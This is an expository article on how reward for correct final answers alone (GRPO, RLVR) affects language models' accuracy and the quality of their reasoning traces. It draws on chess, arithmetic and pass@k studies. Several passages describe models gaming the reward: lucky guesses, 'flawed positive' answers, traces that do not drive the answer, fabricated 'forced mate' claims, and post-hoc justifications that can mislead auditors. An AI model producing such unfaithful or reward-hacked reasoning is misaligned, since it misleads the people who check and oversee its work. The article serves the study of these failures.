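# What training on correct answers alone does to a language model's accuracy and reasoning

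## Training a model on correct answers alone

Outcome-only training is reinforcement learning that rewards a language model only for its final answer, not for the reasoning it writes beforehand. Developers use it where a program can check the answer, mainly in mathematics, coding and logic puzzles. The method spread quickly after the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). During training, its model R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, without first learning to imitate worked solutions. Few researchers dispute that this training raises accuracy, but published results conflict on how it affects reasoning. This is partly because research groups have measured different things as "reasoning quality".

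A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It can answer a question at once, or it can write out some working first. That working is the reasoning trace. DeepSeek's prompt told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, which lets a program separate the two. Suppose the question is: a box holds six rows of four eggs, and five of the eggs are bad; how many are good? A model might write the following trace (an invented one) and then answer 19:

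> Six rows of four make 24 eggs. That is three dozen. Five are bad, so 24 − 5 = 19 are good.

The answer is right. The second sentence is wrong, since 24 is two dozen, but nothing after it depends on the mistake.

Developers have two main ways of improving a model on such questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate solutions written by people or a stronger model, by raising the probability of each token in them. Producing the solutions is the expensive part. In *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of AI agents, Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue that having human annotators produce complete worked examples of long tasks, such as writing a research report, is too expensive and often infeasible. Reinforcement learning needs no worked examples. The model makes its own attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones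 less likely.

An earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), describes SFT and reinforcement learning with one formula, in which each token gets a push towards higher probability, multiplied by a weight. In SFT the text comes from a fixed collection and the weight is always 1. In reinforcement learning the text can come from the model itself, and the weight depends on the reward, so it can be negative and make a token less likely. Many developers use SFT first to set the form of the trace, then reinforcement learning.

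An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. In the egg problem, it is 1 for "19" and 0 for anything else. A process reward scores the steps of the trace, so a person or a program has to assess "that is three dozen" separately from "24 − 5 = 19". When a program checks the answer, researchers call the training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it is usually outcome-only. R1-Zero's reward also included a component for using the tags properly, but that component did not depend on the text between them. The finished R1 model is a less pure example of outcome-only training, because DeepSeek also rewarded it for keeping the trace in one language.

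### One GRPO step

A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. It improves a model in small steps, and R1-Zero's training took 10,400 of them.

A training step begins with the model writing several responses to the same question, each with a trace and an answer. DeepSeek drew 64 responses per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for R1-Zero, while Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) drew eight in *Token Hidden Reward*. Groups are often large because GRPO values a response only relative to the others for the same question, and a bigger group gives a better comparison, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

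A program then compares each answer with the reference answer and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. From the rewards the algorithm computes an advantage for each response:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If correct responses get a reward of 1, incorrect ones get 0, and a fraction q of the group is correct, then μ = q and σ = √(q(1 − q)). A correct response therefore has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), and an incorrect one has an advantage of −√(q/(1 − q)).

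A correct response has a larger advantage when fewer of the responses are correct. For example, if four of eight responses to the egg problem end in the correct answer, 19, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct response then has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each incorrect one has an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. If only two of the eight are correct, the average falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58.

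| Correct responses out of 8 | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

When all eight answers are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (The formula strictly gives zero divided by zero, which developers treat as zero.) The same happens when all eight are wrong. Deng and colleagues discard such groups and sample again until they have a full batch. This matters for reasoning because a question that the model always answers correctly drops out of training. Even if half the traces behind those answers contained errors, the algorithm would have no signal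 with which to correct them.

The step ends by updating the model. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage, given the tokens before it, and lowers it for every token in a response with a negative advantage. To keep the change small, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value (20% in either direction for Deng and colleagues), and a penalty helps keep the model close to a reference copy. The next step uses responses from the updated model. Each of R1-Zero's steps covered 32 questions with 16 responses each, for a total of 512.

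During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. They can then compare, for example, the checkpoint from step 2,000 with the one from step 8,000 and release whichever is better. The obvious measure for comparing them is accuracy on questions outside the training set.

### A wrong step in a right response

If the egg trace above is one of two correct responses in a group of eight, every token in it receives an advantage of +1.73, including those in "24 − 5 = 19" and "That is three dozen". *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that all tokens in a response have the same advantage. The only reward comes at the end, so the return from every position equals that reward. Filler therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026)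 adds that this uniform credit dilutes the training signal at the tokens that decide the outcome.

Correct steps can also be penalized when the final answer is wrong. Another response in the group might begin "Six rows of four make 24 eggs", then subtract incorrectly and answer 18. Its first sentence is true but receives −0.58 like the rest of the response. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) presents evidence that a substantial fraction of incorrect responses contain reasoning that was on the way to a correct solution.

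A process reward can give the steps of a single response different advantages. In the version from *DeepSeekMath*, a second model scores each step, and the algorithm normalises the scores across the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the response. If the three sentences of the egg trace had normalised scores of +1, −1 and +1, tokens in the first and third sentences would have an advantage of +1. Tokens in the second sentence, which is false, would have an advantage of 0, so training would not reinforce them.

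Outcome-only training does not necessarily strengthen every error it meets, even though it credits all tokens in a response equally, because tokens with the same advantage can change in probability by different amounts. Deng and colleagues found that a small subset of tokens dominates the effect of training, and that accuracy stayed about the same when they switched off the advantage for all the others. But their measure of a token's influence depends on how closely its context and prediction error resemble those of tokens in correct responses, and has no term for whether a step is true. The uneven effect therefore does not guarantee that true steps gain the most.

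Also, a wrong step that usually spoils the answer will appear mostly in incorrect responses, so its probability should fall over many groups, even if a single update raises it. The errors to worry about are those that leave the answer correct, like the slip over the dozens, and lucky guesses.

Researchers call a response with a correct answer and unsound reasoning a flawed positive. According to *FAPO* (2025), flawed positives made up 20% to 40% of the correct responses from a range of models before reinforcement learning began. A language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the responses, so any errors it made affect that figure. In the paper's simulation of training, accuracy rose steadily while the flawed share stayed at around 30%. The simulation used each sample's accuracy as a stand-in for its stage of learning, so it is weaker evidence than a real training run. *FAPO* also presents flawed positives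 as useful stepping stones that speed up early gains.

*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* took correct responses from two open models, kept the first 90% of each trace, and had a model write a new ending. The new ending should reach the same answer if the earlier reasoning had already settled it, but sometimes it did not. The paper identifies short correct responses as the most likely to rest on inconclusive reasoning, though even a perfect answer checker would have given them full reward.

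### Why developers reward only the answer

The most obvious reason to train a model on correct answers alone is that a program can check millions of them, by matching a number against a reference or running code against a set of tests. DeepSeek's training set for R1 included 26,000 math problems with definite answers but left out proofs, because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

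Scoring steps requires people or another model. People are slow and make mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of wrong labels at about 20% in PRM800K, a well-known set of step-by-step judgements by trained annotators. A learned reward model is open to reward hacking, in which training finds text that scores highly without being good. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this, along with the computing needed to retrain such models, as the reason for keeping learned reward models out of the training on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek made this choice although its own earlier experiments, on a small model, had found higher accuracy with a process reward than with an outcome reward. Its researchers also suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what a model could discover, and that leaving the reasoning trace unscored would allow better strategies to emerge.

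A sound checker is hard to trick into accepting a wrong answer, but it rewards a lucky guess as much as a correct solution. DeepSeek's data also included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, so a blind guess would earn full reward between one-eighth and one-quarter of the time. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that because every path to the right answer has the same value, a model may settle on a low-effort policy of retrieving or guessing the answer first and then generating a plausible justification for it. The theory shows only that the reward permits this. Whether trained models do it has to be measured, and the result can depend on the measure chosen.

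### Five meanings of reasoning quality

The egg trace passes some tests of quality and fails others, so whether reasoning gets worse depends on which test is used.

The most natural test is whether the steps are correct. The egg trace fails it, because 24 is not three dozen, but the result can depend on how the steps are checked. In a study of grade-school mathematics problems, *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of arithmetic claims that work out to the stated value. A checker that looked only for equations would miss the sentence about dozens. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a stricter standard that requires the whole trace to be logically accurate and complete.

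A response is internally consistent if its final answer matches the trace's conclusion. The egg trace reaches 19 and the model answers 19, so the response passes. If the model had written the same trace and then answered 18, the response would have failed, even though the steps were the same. Kim and colleagues also apply this test to chess. Their traces include an estimate of each candidate move's chance of winning, and a response is consistent if the model chooses the move with the highest estimate, even if all the estimates are badly wrong.

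Judged quality means ratings by people or by another language model. Kim and colleagues had three language models rate their chess traces from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The egg trace would probably score well on clarity and fluency and lose marks only if the judge checked the facts.

Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on its own reasoning trace, which can't be determined by reading the trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test it by cutting the trace off at successive points and forcing the model to answer at each one. On the egg problem, which is easy, the model might give 19 with the same confidence after the first word of the trace as after the last. If so, the trace has almost no causal importance, however sensible it looks.

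Sufficiency, also from Yu and colleagues, means that a reader can recover the answer from the trace without seeing the question. They first remove the stated answer so that the reader cannot copy it. With "19" removed, the egg trace still contains "24 − 5", so it passes. A trace that read "count the eggs, then take away the bad ones" would fail, even though it is correct. Yu and colleagues stress that a trace can have either of their two properties without the other. The answer may not depend at all on a detailed, easily checked trace, or it may depend heavily on one too vague for anyone else to follow.

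### Three views, and who needs the trace

Kim and colleagues argue that training on correct answers alone damages reasoning. In their chess and mathematics experiments, accuracy rose sharply, but the answers agreed less often with the reasoning traces before them. Wen and colleagues argue that it improves reasoning, because sound traces lead to right answers more often than unsound ones do, so rewarding right answers favours sound traces on average. Yu and colleagues find that the effect depends on the task and the starting model. Causal importance fell in 19 of the 40 tasks they tried, and sufficiency fell in 17. The three groups used different measures, so their findings do not flatly contradict each other, but they could lead a developer to different decisions.

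Someone who only wants to know how many eggs are good can ignore the trace, but many people use it for other purposes. Yu and colleagues mention users who have to decide whether to trust an answer, find an error in it or learn from it, and Kim and colleagues add debugging, auditing and reuse of the trace in later work. Correct steps matter most to a student, who would learn something false about dozens from the egg trace even though the response earned full reward. An auditor who wants to know what produced a decision needs a trace with causal importance, and a tidy trace that had no influence on the answer would mislead the auditor more than no trace at all. A colleague who has to check the result by hand needs a trace with sufficiency.

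A trace's tone is a poor guide to any of this. For R1, DeepSeek had annotators rewrite example traces in a natural, first-person style because users find it more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model without good reason.

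## The view that it damages reasoning

The evidence against outcome-only training comes from experiments in which accuracy rose while some measure of the reasoning trace got worse. The most detailed is Kim and colleagues' chess study, published in May 2026. Two earlier projects, at OpenAI and DeepSeek, produced models that were good at finding answers but hard to follow.

### Two early signs

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether people could still check a model's solutions after training that rewarded only correct answers. They started with a model from the GPT-4 family that had already learned from a range of mathematical text, including human-written derivations. They then trained it on grade-school word problems with PPO, an older algorithm that GRPO simplifies.

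Accuracy became high, but the solutions grew longer as the model started to solve each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Accuracy fell sharply at around 8,000 steps because the solutions had reached the maximum length allowed.

Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. The solutions came from the model before reinforcement learning and from its checkpoints at 3,000 and 7,000 steps. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The full study, which also covered models trained in other ways, collected 15,983 judgements.

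The contractors could reliably judge whether the early solutions were correct, but they were slower and less accurate with the later ones. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a shorter account of the same work, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions. The decline was largest on questions that the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

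These results concern legibility, meaning how easily a reader can check a solution. A solution can become less legible without containing a false step. Solving a problem in three ways might even help a model avoid mistakes, but a contractor with 45 seconds cannot read all three. A longer time limit might have narrowed the gap, and the study used only one dataset, of fairly easy problems. Still, it compared checkpoints from a single training run and used human judges, so it is good evidence that outcome-only training can make solutions harder to check.

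Kirchner and colleagues changed the reward to keep the solutions legible, but they had to give up some accuracy. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax and are still looking for ways to avoid it. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) train a second model to rewrite finished solutions so that they are easier to check.

DeepSeek met a similar problem with R1-Zero in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's traces were hard to read and occasionally mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek suspected that the mixing came from the base model, whose training text was mostly in those two languages. The reward did not penalize mixing, so a trace with the right answer and tags earned the same whether or not it switched languages.

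When DeepSeek trained the later R1 model, it added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the trace that were in the target language. The traces became more readable, but performance fell slightly. Switching languages may have helped the model a little, or perhaps any extra constraint would have slightly lowered performance. Even with this reward, DeepSeek found some of the output chaotic, so it filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code and reused the rest as examples for SFT.

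R1-Zero's traces are evidence of poor readability, but they do not show whether its reasoning steps became less sound. A trace in two languages can still contain correct mathematics. R1-Zero also checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often as training went on, which DeepSeek presents as better reasoning.

### Why chess allows the steps to be checked

Chess gives researchers a reliable way to check whether a model's reasoning steps become less sound. The rules determine whether a move captures a piece or gives check. A chess engine, a program that plays far better than any person, can estimate who is winning and what the best continuation is. Kim and colleagues used the engine Stockfish to check the individual claims in a model's trace.

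They first needed traces that a program could read. They took 10,000 positions with existing Stockfish analysis from the chess site Lichess and turned each analysis into an example trace. Each trace lists the engine's three best moves, and for each one gives any capture, check or forced mate, the advantage in pawns, the player's chance of winning and a likely continuation. It ends with the move that has the highest chance of winning. SFT on these examples taught the models to write their reasoning in this format.

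The chance of winning, or win rate, comes from a standard Lichess formula, which simplifies to:

Win rate = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

Here c is the player's advantage in hundredths of a pawn, as judged by the engine. A level position gives 50%, and an advantage of three pawns (c = 300) gives about 75%. This number is difficult to estimate well because it depends on what will happen many moves later.

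For reinforcement learning, Kim and colleagues used 50,000 Lichess puzzles and held back another 1,000 for testing. In a puzzle, any move other than the best one makes the position much worse. Training lasted 300 GRPO steps, each using 128 positions with eight responses per position.

A separate neural network estimated the chance of winning after the model's chosen move, and this estimate, between 0 and 1, replaced the usual check for a right or wrong answer as the reward. A move that left a 70% chance of winning would earn 0.7, even if a better move existed. Kim and colleagues chose this graded reward because earlier work had found that it helps training converge. The training was still outcome-only, because the network assessed only the position and the final move, not the trace. The models also received a reward for following the output format.

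A model trained on a learned reward might find moves that the network overrates. But accuracy in the results below is the share of test positions in which the model chose the best move, so the gains cannot come only from overrated moves.

### Results before and after training

The main experiments used two models with about eight billion parameters each. Qwen3-8B was made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on two smaller Qwen models. In the table below, each cell shows the value after SFT, then the value after outcome-only training.

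| Model | Accuracy | Win-rate error | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.212 → 0.534 | 0.310 → 0.452 | 0.961 → 0.721 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.215 → 0.541 | 0.346 → 0.732 | 0.978 → 0.312 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.164 → 0.546 | 0.363 → 1.0 | 0.964 → 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.128 → 0.514 | 0.446 → 0.999 | 0.929 → 0.001 |

The positions had 27 legal moves on average, so finding the best one more than half the time is an achievement. The win-rate error, which is the average gap between the model's estimated win rate and the engine's, grew from 31 to 45 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and more than doubled for the Llama model.

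After training, the Llama model chose the best move in 54% of positions, but it chose the move rated highest in its own trace in only 31%. So in at least 23% of positions, it gave the right answer after a trace that did not support it. These answers are flawed positives, and they received the same reward as other correct answers.

After SFT, Qwen3-8B started out following its own estimates 96% of the time but finding the best move only 21% of the time. Its estimates were poor, so following them often led to bad moves. The model could have earned more reward either by making better estimates or by relying on them less. The reward did not distinguish between the two, and the results suggest that the model learned to rely on its estimates less.

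The models' accuracy at identifying which piece a move captured also fell, from 0.399 to 0.215 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.463 to 0.120 for the Llama model. Qwen3-8B analysed an average of 1.65 distinct moves per position, down from about 2.2. Its predicted continuations matched the engine's less often (0.183, down from 0.323), while the Llama model's match rate hardly changed.

However, both models became more likely to include the engine's top moves among the candidates they discussed. Qwen3-8B's score for identifying checks also rose sharply, from 0.651 to 0.936, though the Llama model's fell. The most consistent damage was to the win-rate estimates and their link to the chosen move.

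The example traces show some of these errors. In one position, a model trained with SFT and then outcome-only rewards chose a rook move that gave check. It wrote that the move forced mate in 10, with a win rate of over 99.99%, but no such mate existed. When it analysed the alternatives, it changed little except the first move. In another position, it invented a "forced mate in 10" for two different checking moves. The model seems to have learned to give check and then announce a forced mate as a rule of thumb. This could work quite well on puzzles, where the solution is often a check. Kim and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate common failures and did not count how often each occurred.

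They also trained models with outcome rewards but without SFT. Qwen3-8B reached an accuracy of 0.507 this way, but some of its traces repeated the same paragraph until the model stopped without an answer. The three language-model judges gave Qwen3-8B's traces an average overall score of 2.58 out of 5 and the Llama model's traces 2.27. Those scores are low, but the judges did not rate the same models before training, so the scores alone cannot show that training made the traces worse.

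### Smaller models

The smaller models gained as much accuracy as the larger ones, but their traces deteriorated more. Qwen3-4B ended with an accuracy of 0.546 and an internal consistency of zero, so every correct move it found followed a trace that failed the consistency test.

Its win-rate error of 1.0 probably means that the model had stopped writing win rates, because the scoring also assigns 1.0 to a missing estimate. To reach 1.0 through bad estimates, the model would have to answer 0% every time the correct value was 100%, and 100% every time it was 0%, with no values in between. Omitting win rates is still a loss to anyone who wanted to use them, but it is a different failure from writing false ones.

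Kim and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more prone to this collapse. They report that the win-rate error passed 0.90 by step 80 in the 1.7B model, step 100 in the 4B model and step 200 in the 8B model. The 8B result conflicts with their results table, which lists an error of 0.452 for Qwen3-8B after training, though the table may describe a different checkpoint. If the higher figure is right, larger size only delayed the damage, and the 8B model's traces eventually became almost as bad as those of the smaller models.

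Factors other than size also affect consistency, because the two 8B models ended at 0.721 and 0.312. All four models are small by current standards, and a trend across three sizes of Qwen is weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

The smallest model, at 1.7B parameters, needed SFT before outcome rewards had any effect. Without it, the model's accuracy stayed at zero and it never produced the required format. This fits how GRPO works, since a group of responses that all earn the same reward provides no training signal.

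### Different length limits

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B without SFT and changed only the maximum length of its responses. The reward again depended on the final move.

With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model often wrote long traces that went through the legal moves without much analysis. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it settled on traces of around 200 tokens and reached similar accuracy. With a limit of 512 tokens, training failed to converge, even though a 200-token trace would fit easily. The model may have needed more room early in training to find a method that worked.

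Comparing the first two limits supports the view that outcome rewards do not determine how a model reasons. Two runs with the same model and reward reached similar accuracy with very different reasoning traces, and the traces differed because of the limit, which has nothing to do with chess.

Kim and colleagues also found that longer traces were less accurate. Under the 2,048-token limit, traces of 256 to 512 tokens led to the best move 86% of the time, compared with only 27% for traces over 1,024 tokens. The rank correlation between length and accuracy was −0.44 under this limit and −0.36 under the 1,024-token limit. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that long traces reflect confusion more than productive thought.

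But harder positions may lead to both longer traces and more errors, just as people spend more time on difficult puzzles and are still more likely to get them wrong. Some of the longest responses may also have run out of space before giving an answer. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing short and long traces for the same position. Without that comparison, the correlation is weak evidence that the reasoning got worse.

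### Grade-school arithmetic

Chess is an unusual task for a language model, and the models in the main comparison had learned their reasoning format from only 10,000 examples. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems. They used Qwen3-0.6B and its base version, which had not had the later training that produces a reasoning model. The table again gives values after SFT and then after outcome-only training.

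| Model | Accuracy | Correct arithmetic steps | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.446 → 0.760 | 0.638 → 0.658 | 0.821 → 0.621 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 0.528 → 0.721 | 0.669 → 0.618 | 0.851 → 0.731 |

According to the abstract, outcome-only training on mathematics improved accuracy but degraded both step-level arithmetic and consistency. The results support only part of this. The share of correct arithmetic steps fell by five percentage points in the base model but rose by two in Qwen3-0.6B, the model in the main experiment. The body of the paper describes this rise as a modest gain, though a change of two points could be noise.

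Internal consistency fell in both models, by 20 points in Qwen3-0.6B and by 12 in the base model. After training, Qwen3-0.6B gave the right answer 76% of the time, but its answer matched the conclusion of its trace only 62% of the time. So in at least 14% of its responses, the answer was correct but the trace reached a different answer or none.

Qwen3-0.6B trained without SFT reached the same accuracy of 0.760, with 68% of its arithmetic steps correct and a consistency of 0.647. Kim and colleagues do not report these measures for the model before any training, so this run cannot show whether the traces got better or worse.

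*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025), another study of GSM8K, examined patterns of errors in reasoning traces. It concluded that reinforcement learning can improve local coherence, meaning how well neighbouring steps fit together, but that this does not guarantee that the whole trace is a valid argument for its answer. Here too, the effect of training depends on which property researchers measure.

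The mathematics results show that the link between the trace and the answer became weaker, but not that the calculations in the trace generally became less accurate.

### Why shortcuts might win

Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the reward, which places no constraint on the trace. A shortcut such as "give check" earns as much reward as careful analysis if it finds good moves often enough, and it may be easier to learn. Once the model's answer comes from the shortcut, the analysis in the trace no longer affects the reward, so training cannot correct errors in the analysis or stop it from disappearing.

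The best evidence for this explanation is a control experiment that also rewarded the checkable claims in the trace. The two 8B models reached about the same accuracy as before, but their consistency stayed at around 0.98. This suggests that the damage came from leaving the trace unrewarded rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Kim and colleagues also edited the traces to see whether the model's answers would change. When they altered the order of the estimated win rates, the outcome-trained model changed its move in only 41.5% of positions. When they replaced the move named in the trace's conclusion, it changed its answer in 57.8%. The estimates therefore influenced the model's choice of move but often did not determine it. There are no matching figures for the model before outcome-only training, so this test does not show that their influence fell.

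*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models on a different task, predicting which research ideas would succeed. One model, trained by reinforcement learning without SFT, first wrote incoherent traces and then no reasoning at all, while still receiving the reward for correct formatting. A model fine-tuned to give its answer directly scored slightly higher than the models that reasoned first. An outcome reward will do little to preserve written reasoning on a task where it barely improves accuracy.

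The same study found that SFT can help. A model that learned from example traces before training with the same reinforcement learning algorithm kept writing coherent reasoning. Under another algorithm, a model with the same SFT tended to make its traces as short as possible. SFT did not prevent the damage in chess, where all four models compared before and after outcome-only training had learned from example traces first. Example traces can therefore delay or prevent the collapse in some settings, but not reliably.

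Training may also reinforce unsound reasoning most strongly on the hardest questions. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that, among responses with correct answers, the reasoning was worse on questions that the model had rarely solved at the start. Since GRPO gives a correct response a larger advantage when few others in its group are correct, a lucky guess on a hard question can be reinforced much more strongly than a sound solution to an easy one.

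That study also found that the model's reasoning stayed poor throughout training on the questions it failed to learn. This is evidence that outcome rewards can fail to repair bad reasoning. It is weaker evidence that they make good reasoning worse, because the reasoning on those questions was poor from the start.

Studies of other models also suggest that training on correct answers alone damages reasoning. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and measured the share of responses in which the trace was correct and agreed with the answer. On the study's basic version of the task, this share generally fell during training, a problem that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

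*RFEval* (2026) alters models' reasoning to test how they respond, and reports that reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning a less faithful account of how it reaches its answer. It explains this much as Kim and colleagues do. SFT directly trains a model to produce a coherent trace and an answer, whereas RLVR mainly scores the format and the final answer. *RFEval* presents this explanation as consistent with its results, but did not test it by changing the reward.

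The proposed mechanism explains how outcome-only training can damage a trace, but whether training favors shortcuts should depend on how much the answer relies on the steps. A model can choose a good chess move without estimating anyone's chance of winning, so it may still be rewarded when its estimate is wrong. On a grade-school mathematics problem, a wrong calculation will often produce a wrong answer, and the reward then indirectly discourages the error. This difference could explain why arithmetic held up in Qwen3-0.6B while the win-rate estimates in chess got much worse. It does not explain why arithmetic got worse in the base model, and Kim and colleagues did not test the explanation directly.

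## The view that it improves reasoning

The view that outcome-only training improves reasoning grew out of a dispute over whether it teaches a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt per question, but the original models overtook them when both were given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, but doesn't add new ones. Wen and colleagues replied that many of the original models' extra successes were right answers reached by bad reasoning. If so, RLVR had improved the models' reasoning in a way that can't be seen by counting right answers.

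### Many attempts at each question

The measure in dispute is pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Yue and colleagues used large values of k because a model can fail a hard question several times and still be able to solve it.

The mathematics experiments used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The trained versions went through GRPO with a reward only for correct answers, and none for formatting. On all six test sets, the trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the untrained models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the untrained 32B model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Two stronger trained models also lost their lead, although they had started nearly 30% ahead.

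A model can become more accurate overall while losing the ability to solve some questions. Suppose that before training it solves question A in 10% of attempts and question B in 2%, and that after training it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average accuracy on the two questions rises from 6% to 45%. But given 128 attempts at each question, the untrained model would almost certainly solve A and would have a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model could solve only A.

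Yue and colleagues saw the same trade-off during training, as pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell. They also found that the untrained models could already have written the trained models' traces, judging by the probabilities the untrained models assigned to those traces. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems it could solve. Yue and colleagues won a best paper runner-up award at NeurIPS 2025, and several later studies adopted their hypothesis.

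When answers are short, a model can score well on pass@k by guessing. Every answer to the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random in that range would have about a 64% chance of answering a given question correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts.

To address this problem, Yue and colleagues read some of the traces themselves. They took the questions that each model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts and looked for at least one sound trace among the correct responses. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, they found one for 24 of the untrained model's 25 questions and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the 2024 AIME, after setting aside one ambiguous case, they found one for 5 of 6 questions for the untrained model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. By this check, the untrained model could usually reach the answer through sound reasoning at least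 once, though the AIME comparison covers very few questions.

### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for the reasoning trace. A question counts as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and a sound trace.

Researchers can estimate both measures from one batch of responses. Suppose a model writes G responses to a question. C of them have the correct answer, and D of them have the correct answer and a sound trace. Then:

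Pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) / (G choose K)

Here "G choose K" is the number of ways to pick K responses from the G, so each fraction is the chance that a random pick contains no success. For example, two of eight responses to the egg problem might give the correct answer, 19, with one of those two containing the slip about dozens. For K = 4, pass@4 is then 1 − 15/70, or 79%, and CoT-Pass@4 is 1 − 35/70, or 50%.

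Qwen2.5-32B's response to a 2024 AIME problem shows how a wrong method can produce a correct answer that a random guess would be unlikely to hit. In the problem, a rhombus ABCD has its corners on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and its diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus. The model, before any reinforcement learning, treated the rhombus as a square, which it need not be, and then put a corner at the wrong distance from the centre. A square with its corners on the hyperbola has BD² = 960, but the second mistake halved the result to 480, which is the correct answer. Pass@K counts this response as a success, and an outcome reward would give it full marks.

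### Why right answers favour sound traces

Wen and colleagues also give a theorem to explain why rewarding correct answers should improve traces. For a given question, let p be the share of the model's responses with a sound trace. Let a be the chance that a response with a sound trace ends in the correct answer, and let b be the same chance for a response with an unsound trace. The theorem assumes that a is greater than b, that the group of responses is large enough to give stable averages, and that the rewards in the group are not all the same.

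A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the expected reward is a for a sound trace and b for an unsound one. The average over the whole group is:

μ = pa + (1 − p)b

To get the advantages, subtract μ from each expected reward and divide by the standard deviation, s = √(μ(1 − μ)). Subtracting μ from a leaves (1 − p)(a − b), and subtracting it from b leaves −p(a − b). The expected advantages are therefore:

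Sound trace: (1 − p)(a − b) / s

Unsound trace: −p(a − b) / s

Since a is greater than b, the first is positive and the second is negative, so on average training makes sound traces more likely and unsound ones less likely.

How strongly training favours sound reasoning depends on the gap between a and b. Suppose that half of the traces are sound, and that 90% of the sound traces and 30% of the unsound ones lead to the correct answer. The average reward is 0.6 and s is about 0.49, so the expected advantage is +0.61 for sound traces and −0.61 for unsound ones. If the percentages are instead 55% and 50%, the average reward is 0.525 and s is about 0.50, so the expected advantages are only +0.05 and −0.05. Random variation within a group of eight or sixteen responses would usually hide an effect this small, and it would show only over many groups.

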